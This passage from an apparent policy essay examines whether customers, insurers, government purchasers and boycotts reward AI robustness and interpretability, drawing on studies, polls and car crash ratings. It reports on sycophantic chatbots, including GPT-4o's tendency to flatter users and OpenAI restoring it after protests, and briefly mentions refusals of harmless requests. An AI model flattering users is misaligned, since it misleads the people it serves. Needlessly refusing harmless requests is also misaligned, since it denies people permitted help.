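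A high score is not enough reason to use a system when nearly every system on sale is bad. If nine of the ten systems are bad, a high score raises the chance that a system is good from 10% to only 25%. A system with a high score would then be right about 34% of the time, and the buyer would do better without it.

The participants' results roughly followed this logic. The accuracy score led to about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions with three bad systems, about 0.8 more with six, and no clear improvement with nine. People who saw the score delegated about as often as people who saw only names, but they chose better systems. Without scores, participants learned little from experience. Even after many rounds, they overestimated how common bad systems were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

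Participants with full information got about three more answers right in every ten decisions than those who faced the same nine bad systems with no information. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, though, even when they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. Delegating everything would have earned them 147 more coins on average, equal to about five more correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, liked to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. A provider that proves its product's quality may therefore win only part of the sales that its quality would justify.

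The experiment's conditions favored labels in some ways, because the scores were free, sellers could not manipulate them, and everybody knew how often they were misleading. Suppose sellers had trained their systems for the test, so that four of the six bad ones got high scores instead of two. Half of the high-scoring systems would then be bad. On average, high-scoring systems would be right 52.5% of the time, and a typical participant would again do better alone. Labels, like robustness standards, therefore need the protection of private tests that are regularly renewed.

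Prices were also fixed, so good sellers could not charge more, and bad sellers did not drive them out the way they do in Akerlof's example. The experiment shows that buyers use information about quality, but not how much more they would pay for a better system.

### What people would pay

The few studies that put a price on explanations disagree. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022) reports a choice experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 Germans. Participants valued explainability, but minor costs were enough to offset it, which is a weaker finding than the title suggests. TUM, the Munich university that ran the study, concludes that consumer demand is unlikely to produce explainable AI without regulation.

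A similar survey of 833 Japanese adults found that they valued transparency more than performance, according to Asia Research News' *AI assistants offer challenging choice*. Culture may explain some of the difference, but the Danish survey gives reason not to compare such rankings without checking which levels of performance and price each survey offered.

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) found that participants in a game would pay an average of 1.0 game coins for a financial AI's advice without an explanation and almost 1.8 with one. The effect was clearest for a general explanation of the adviser and for one based on its performance, and weaker for explanations that listed the features behind the advice, as methods such as SHAP do. Game coins are a poor guide to real spending, and a higher price does not show that the explanation was true. Fluent explanations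 can make people trust wrong answers, so a provider might earn the extra money with an explanation that is persuasive but false.

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that people generally preferred explanations that ranked the most important factors to counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. Negative decisions were the exception, which supports giving counterfactuals to refused loan applicants.

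Business customers may have other priorities. Ploug and colleagues cite a study of how industry experts chose an AI system to help maintain aircraft turbines. Performance had a weight of 0.61 in their choices, and explainability had a weight of 0.20. If banks choose the same way, they will press suppliers about accuracy first, and the applicants who want reasons for decisions have no say in the purchase.

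Customers sometimes notice a fault without a label. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether users prefer chatbots that flatter and agree with them. Participants found a more sycophantic version slightly less useful, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. The effect on demand was very small, even though they could observe the trait directly. A weakness to prompt injection would probably affect demand even less, because users can't see it until someone exploits it.

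### Voters and buyers

As voters, Americans are much more demanding. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a September survey, found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a poll the following month by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

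Someone can support a strict rule and still buy the cheaper product without being inconsistent. Suppose everyone in a country uses the same AI assistant, and a more robust version costs £2 more a year. If everyone switched, each person would avoid £5 of expected harm a year, mostly from fraud that criminals commit by hijacking other people's assistants. A person who switched alone would avoid only 50p of it. That person would therefore lose £1.50 a year by buying the robust version alone, but gain £3 from a rule that made everyone use it.

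Low willingness to pay is therefore better evidence against demanding explanations from a personal assistant than against demanding robustness to hijacking. Explanations mainly benefit the user, so if users won't pay a small sum for them, they are probably not worth much, unless users can't tell whether they are accurate. Robustness to hijacking also protects other people, so its market price would understate its value even if every buyer were fully informed.

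Public purchasing can bring the two roles closer together. In the medical questions, jurors considered which system the National Health Service should choose, so they were advising a buyer that spends taxpayers' money and treats the whole population. A health service can consider harm to everyone it treats, which a single customer has little reason to do.

The polls are limited too, because they mention almost nothing that respondents themselves would have to give up. Slower development sounds like a burden on AI companies, and respondents did not have to say how much more they would pay for a chatbot or how many harmless requests they would let it refuse. "Independent safety standards" could also mean many things. The phrase covers robustness tests fairly well, but people can support such standards without wanting every model to be made interpretable. A more useful poll would describe one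 test, state how much it would add to a monthly subscription, and ask half the respondents whether they would buy the tested product and the other half whether the law should require the test.

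## What customer pressure has achieved in practice

Customers can change how a company builds its products only if they see a difference between products, care about it and are able to switch, and the company links the lost sales to the cause. One weak step can be enough to prevent the change, because the steps multiply. Suppose 1,000 lenders buy a credit model. If 40% of them know that a rival's model is more robust, a quarter of those care enough to move, and 30% of those can get out of their contracts, the provider loses 30 customers (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3%) and may blame its prices. If only 4% of the lenders know, it loses three and probably doesn't notice.

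### Car crash ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has crashed new cars and published the results since 1995. In 2012 it added a harder test, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reports a survey of dealers after the institute published results for small SUVs. Subaru dealers sold 14% more Foresters, a top performer, in the week after the announcement than in the week before. Sales of the Jeep Patriot, which got the lowest rating, fell by only 2%.

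Those figures overstate the rating's effect on the Forester, since sales of other Subarus also rose by about 9%. Part of a holiday weekend fell in the second week, which may have raised sales, though Jeep's total sales rose by only 1% over the same period. The Patriot's result suggests that bad news spreads less widely than good news. Only 38% of the Jeep dealers knew about the poor rating, while 93% of the Subaru dealers knew about the good one.

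*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) separates the effect of the institute's Top Safety Pick award from the quality of the car, using sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019. The institute changes the award's criteria every year, so a car with the same crash results might win in one year and not in another. Winning raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model from 0.6% of the market to about 0.66%. Some of this increase comes from dealers advertising the award, but the manufacturer gets the extra sales either way.

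Manufacturers responded to the small overlap crash test that IIHS introduced in 2012. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that 13 of them had since changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. But the test covered only the driver's side. When IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings on the passenger's side, only one did well enough for a good rating. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the structure caved in 13 inches further than on the driver's side. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017.

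IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers compared death rates in cars rated good with those in cars rated lower, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had never risen. This method attributes the whole improvement to the ratings, although some of it would have come anyway from new technology and government standards. Even half the estimate would be a large effect for a programme that cost insurers $600 million.

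Ratings can put pressure on carmakers even if most buyers don't follow them closely. In a YouGov survey, 59% of respondents were unsure of their own car's US government rating. Car Dealer Magazine (2023) reports that British buyers know similarly little about ratings, yet 43.5% of them would not consider a car with fewer than four stars. A manufacturer that fears losing those buyers has a reason to redesign the car for everyone.

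Ratings do not work everywhere. In 2016, a British charity gave several popular Indian cars zero stars, but Modi found in *Car sales growth drives over failure in crash test* that Indian car sales kept growing. Ratings also stop helping buyers choose once nearly every car does well, and the National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the US government's stars "a mere participation trophy". The insurers' institute deals with this by making its tests harder, much as Gray Swan renews its attacks on AI models.

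Crash ratings are weakest at protecting people outside the car. A heavier car protects its own occupants better but is more dangerous to the people it hits. Duong and Scott estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds in one car makes a death in the other 31% more likely. Both American rating programmes avoid rewarding weight by comparing only cars of similar size. Duong and Scott calculate that if the programmes fully informed buyers about the effects of weight, people would buy heavier cars to protect themselves from other people's heavier cars. More information can therefore make a market less safe when some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

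The US government's car safety program has been slower to reward protection for pedestrians than for buyers. The government has published crash results since 1979, but NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) delayed the program's first credit for protecting pedestrians until model year 2027, after manufacturers asked for more time. The agency had done well with collision warnings, which mainly help buyers. It began recommending cars with effective warnings in 2011, and the share of cars that met its criteria rose from about 6% to 92% by 2023.

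### Security labels for connected devices

Security is harder to sell than crash protection because the owner of a hacked device may never notice. In 2016 criminals used the Mirai software to take over cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords, and knocked major websites offline with the hacked devices. Most of the owners lost almost nothing. Buyers have very little reason to demand protection against this kind of attack, although they have some reason to want a camera that strangers can't watch through.

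A label can help customers take security into account when they buy. *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay* (2020), by Shane Johnson and colleagues, found that British consumers choosing between imaginary products were more likely to pick devices with a security label. Singapore introduced a four-level security label in 2020. The lowest level covers basics such as unique passwords and software updates, and the highest includes tests in which experts try to break in. The scheme is voluntary for most products, but Singapore made the lowest level compulsory for home routers because attackers can use them against other people.

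The United States relied on voluntary participation and achieved much less. Its communications regulator approved the Cyber Trust Mark, a label for secure household devices, in March 2024. UL Solutions, the testing company that was to run the scheme, withdrew in December 2025 after the regulator investigated the company's ties to China. Britain consulted on a compulsory label in 2019 but chose minimum requirements instead. Since April 2024 it has banned manufacturers from selling connected devices with a shared default password, a rule that works without buyers having to compare products.

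A label for AI agents would fall between the two cases. Buyers would probably care about a score for resistance to prompt injection, because these attacks often cost them money, but few would pay extra for resistance to jailbreaks.

### Ratings of AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and products. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 six months later. Much of the rise came from reports that the researchers invited developers to submit, which on average revealed new information on about 17 indicators.

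The gain did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40. Part of the fall is due to changes in the indicators and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven developers submitted reports and the researchers had to compile the other six. Anthropic was one of those six, and its sales still grew very quickly.

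The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, uses a panel of experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and governance. The three highest-ranked companies improved at first and then stopped:

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | C+ | C | C− |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |
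| July 2026 | C+ | C | C |

The institute changed its indicators between editions, so small changes from one edition to the next mean little. Companies have responded mostly by answering questions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the index's survey for the first time in December 2025. According to LexisNexis, xAI answered a request for comment on that edition with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic reply.

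The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. These were the promises that mattered most to the index's panel. Anthropic still ranked first. A company can rank first by being better than its rivals even while all of them get worse, which is one reason to also publish scores against a fixed standard.

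Neither index does much to promote interpretability or robustness. The transparency index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by honestly describing a fragile model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the safety index relies largely on documents and survey answers, so a good grade does not show how well a model resists attack. The safety index's reviewers also doubted the value of interpretability, arguing that "detection is not prevention", and advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

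The larger difference from crash ratings is that researchers have estimated how a Top Safety Pick award affects a car's sales, but nobody has done the same for either AI index. Crash ratings also apply to individual products, while Anthropic's C+ applies to the company. The grade therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, whereas Gray Swan's figures on prompt injection would distinguish them.

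### What business buyers ask for

Business customers are likely to have more influence than individuals. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) attributes about 80% of Anthropic's revenue to business customers and developers, and one large bank is worth thousands of subscribers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies selling only to businesses disclosed considerably more than those that also sell to consumers. They earned about five times as many points on the parts of the index about data and computing power. There were only four of these companies, though, and they may differ from the others in other ways.

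Surveys suggest that buyers care about security but seldom change suppliers over it. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz asked 100 chief information officers how they chose AI models, and reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy. It also reported that switching was getting harder because companies had built complicated agents around particular models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found the same year that only 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed suppliers in the previous 12 months, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Better performance was the main reason for switching.

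Business buyers won one clear concession. In 2023, many worried that they would be sued if an AI product copied somebody's work. That September, Microsoft promised to cover its customers' legal costs in such cases, and Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic followed within about four months. All the conditions for effective customer pressure were met. The risk was in the news, buyers would have paid for it, few companies had yet committed to a supplier, and lawyers told the sellers exactly what was blocking the deal. Microsoft's promise applied only to customers who kept its content filters on, which also gave them a reason to use a safeguard.

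Customers seldom set such precise terms for robustness. They usually send a security questionnaire with questions such as whether the provider tests for prompt injection, and a provider that ran one weak test can answer yes. Many also ask for certification to standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how a company manages AI risks but sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. A bank would learn more by asking for the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a named benchmark, and more still by attacking the product itself.

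Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required some financial firms to demand more from their suppliers. Their contracts for critical technology services must give them the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and must require the supplier to cooperate in certain tests that imitate real attackers. A small bank could not have won these terms from a large cloud company by threatening to leave. Because the law requires every bank to demand the same terms, a supplier that refuses them would lose the whole sector.

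Companies also supply explanations mainly because of legal duties. American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit, so companies that sell credit scores supply a list of reasons with each score. Without those reasons, even a very accurate score would be of little use to a lender. The lenders' demand is a form of customer pressure, but it stems from applicants' legal right to reasons.

Banks are also beginning to use mechanistic interpretability. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with it. Tatsat and Shater had argued in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) that finance needed such methods because it is heavily regulated, and suggested using them to detect bias and invented facts in the output of language models. Their work suggests that a bank might want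 to understand how a model works internally for its own reasons, but it does not show that Barclays has chosen or rejected a supplier on this basis.

If more banks adopted methods like this, suppliers would have a reason to share their models' activations. Suppliers could then measure the commercial value of interpretability by the contracts they won because buyers could inspect their models' internals.

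Customer demand might grow if governments weaken their transparency rules. McLaughlin (2026), in *If AI transparency rules weaken, enterprise tech teams will inherit the risk*, argues that weaker rules shift accountability to the businesses that use AI. They would then have more reason to question suppliers, but less information to help them do it.

### Insurers

An insurer can put a price on poor robustness. If a bank's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of being hijacked, and a hijacking would cost £10 million, the expected annual loss is £200,000. An insurer that adds 30% for costs and profit would charge £260,000. If testing and repairs halve the chance, the premium falls to £130,000, so the bank gains if they cost less than the £130,000 it saves. The insurer has to trust the test, so it may insist on choosing the tester.

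Some insurers have decided not to sell this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for claims from almost any use of AI. One difficulty is that many policyholders may claim at once. If 10,000 firms use the same model and one flaw costs each of them £50,000, insurers face £500 million of claims from a single cause, and selling more policies does not spread the risk.

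An insurance exclusion can put pressure on a provider, because a customer who must bear the loss will ask harder questions. It can also just leave victims with nobody able to pay them. The better outcome depends on whether a firm that passes a test can buy the cover back.

A few companies insure against AI failures. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began using the Lloyd's of London market to sell policies that pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did in Armilla's assessment. These policies cover the kind of failure the mortgage models had in 2007. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires independent testing against attacks. Both products are too new for anyone to know whether insured systems fail less often.

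Insurers have much less reason to reward interpretability than robustness. They pay for losses, so a model that causes few losses is profitable to insure even if it is opaque. They might value records that show why a system failed, since these help settle who should pay. Insurance also protects third parties only to the extent that they can sue. If an applicant is wrongly refused but cannot prove a claim, the insurer pays nothing and the premium does not change.

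### Governments as customers

A government can use its purchasing requirements to protect people affected by the systems it buys. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers federal systems that make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit. Departments must assess a system's impact and test it for unintended bias before using it. If the system has more than a small impact, anyone who is refused must get a meaningful explanation of how and why. When a department buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to access and test it. A supplier that won't allow this cannot sell to those departments, but it can still sell to other customers in Canada.

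American rules emphasise testing more than explanation. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, or stop using it. Agencies had a year to comply, and senior officials could grant waivers. Cloud services also need a separate security authorisation. These requirements affect people who have no say in the purchase, such as someone whose disability claim an AI system helps to assess.

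A second set of American rules began with an executive order of July 2025, under which agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That December, the budget office told agencies to obtain basic documents about a model. But under the order, officials should avoid, where practicable, requiring companies to disclose a model's parameters. Protecting trade secrets is understandable, but it means the largest single buyer is not using its position to get researchers access to the inner workings of these models.

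A powerful customer can also demand fewer safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to give the military unrestricted use of its Claude models or be labelled a supply chain risk, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). The label would end the company's federal contracts and stop government contractors from working with it. Anthropic refused, objecting to uses such as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These limits concern how people use a model, not how robust it is, but the Pentagon applied pressure the way any purchasing requirement does, through the threat of lost business.

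### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

That dispute set off a consumer revolt against OpenAI, the largest so far against any AI company. A campaign called QuitGPT was already under way. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to donations of $12.5 million each by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a group that supports Donald Trump. The organisers counted more than 17,000 pledges to cancel. Even if all of them had come from people paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost only about $4 million a year, out of revenue in the tens of billions.

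On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in Anthropic's place. The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were almost four times the previous day's, and downloads fell by 13%, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude became the most popular iPhone app that Saturday.

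These are daily spikes, and longer records are less dramatic. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs, gives each app's share of daily American users among the seven largest chatbot apps:

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell about 3 points in February, nearly all of it before the deal, and about 3 more in March. But it had been losing share since August 2025, when it held 57%, mostly to Google's Gemini, so any effect of the boycott is hard to see in its figures. Claude's gain is much clearer, but Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl in February, and the dispute gave it weeks of free publicity. Many of Claude's new users probably kept using ChatGPT as well. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer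 AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June and found that four in five had tried a second assistant. ChatGPT was still the main assistant for 58%, and Claude for 7%.

Surveys of the general population show a smaller change. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.3% a month later. The first survey took place just after the deal, so the surveys missed any jump over that weekend, and Epoch AI warns that the figures cannot show what caused the rise.

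OpenAI reacted much faster than the market did. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company should not have rushed the deal and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Customer pressure was hard to ignore because the complaint was easy to understand, switching took a few minutes, and the timing made it clear why customers were leaving. Altman may also have worried about employees and politicians.

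The campaign was also about more than its members' own interests, since most people who left had no reason to expect the Pentagon to spy on them in particular. But it made no demands about interpretability or robustness. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that by mid-2026 the campaign's organisers were objecting to OpenAI's power, influence and political clout. A slow decline in resistance to prompt injection would give people no single event to rally around, unless a serious attack made the news.

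### When customers want the less safe product

OpenAI had given in to its users once before, over a change that made its product safer. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model that many people liked for its warmth but that also tended to flatter them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on questions designed to provoke flattery. Users protested, some of them grieving for what felt like a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It also began making GPT-5 warmer.

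All four steps worked here too. Users noticed the change overnight, cared a great deal, could cancel, and told the company why. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Many of the others could not have chosen it without paying, so this figure doesn't measure how many wanted it. Still, a small and devoted group had probably delayed the model's retirement by six months. The experimental finding that users slightly disfavoured a sycophantic chatbot may still hold for the average user, because the people who protested were not typical.

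More ordinary complaints can also compete with safety. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) studied Reddit posts around the release of new models and found that a major complaint after Claude 4.1 came out in 2025 was a new weekly usage limit. Filters that run on every request use computing power, and a company whose customers are angry about usage limits has a reason to make its filters use less of it. Refusals of harmless requests annoy customers immediately, but almost none of them see the attacks that a filter stops.

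### Who gains from each kind of pressure

| Channel | Robustness | Interpretability or explainability | People who are not customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security labels | Rewarded if the label tests it | Not rewarded | Protected when a minimum level is compulsory |
| Ratings of AI companies | Barely measured | Barely measured | An aim of the safety index, with no known effect on sales |
| Business contracts | Rewarded when failures cost the buyer money | Explanations rewarded where law requires reasons | Protected mainly through the buyer's legal duties |
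| Insurance | Rewarded if insurers trust the tests | Little reward | Protected as far as they can sue |
| Government purchasing | Required for some uses | Explanations required in Canada | Protected if the purchasing rules mention them |
| Consumer boycotts | No clear case so far | No clear case so far | Protected only when their cause becomes popular |

Robustness has better prospects than interpretability because more of these buyers lose money when a product isn't robust. A government or an insurers' association could speed this up by publishing attack results for each product, as crash testers do for each car, and by including attacks that harm only people other than the buyer. Insurers funded crash tests because they covered the losses from crashes, and they will have the same reason to fund AI tests only if they keep covering losses from AI.

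Mechanistic interpretability has hardly any paying customers yet. Barclays' analysts are an early exception. A bank in their position could start by asking each supplier for access to activations and recording which refuse.
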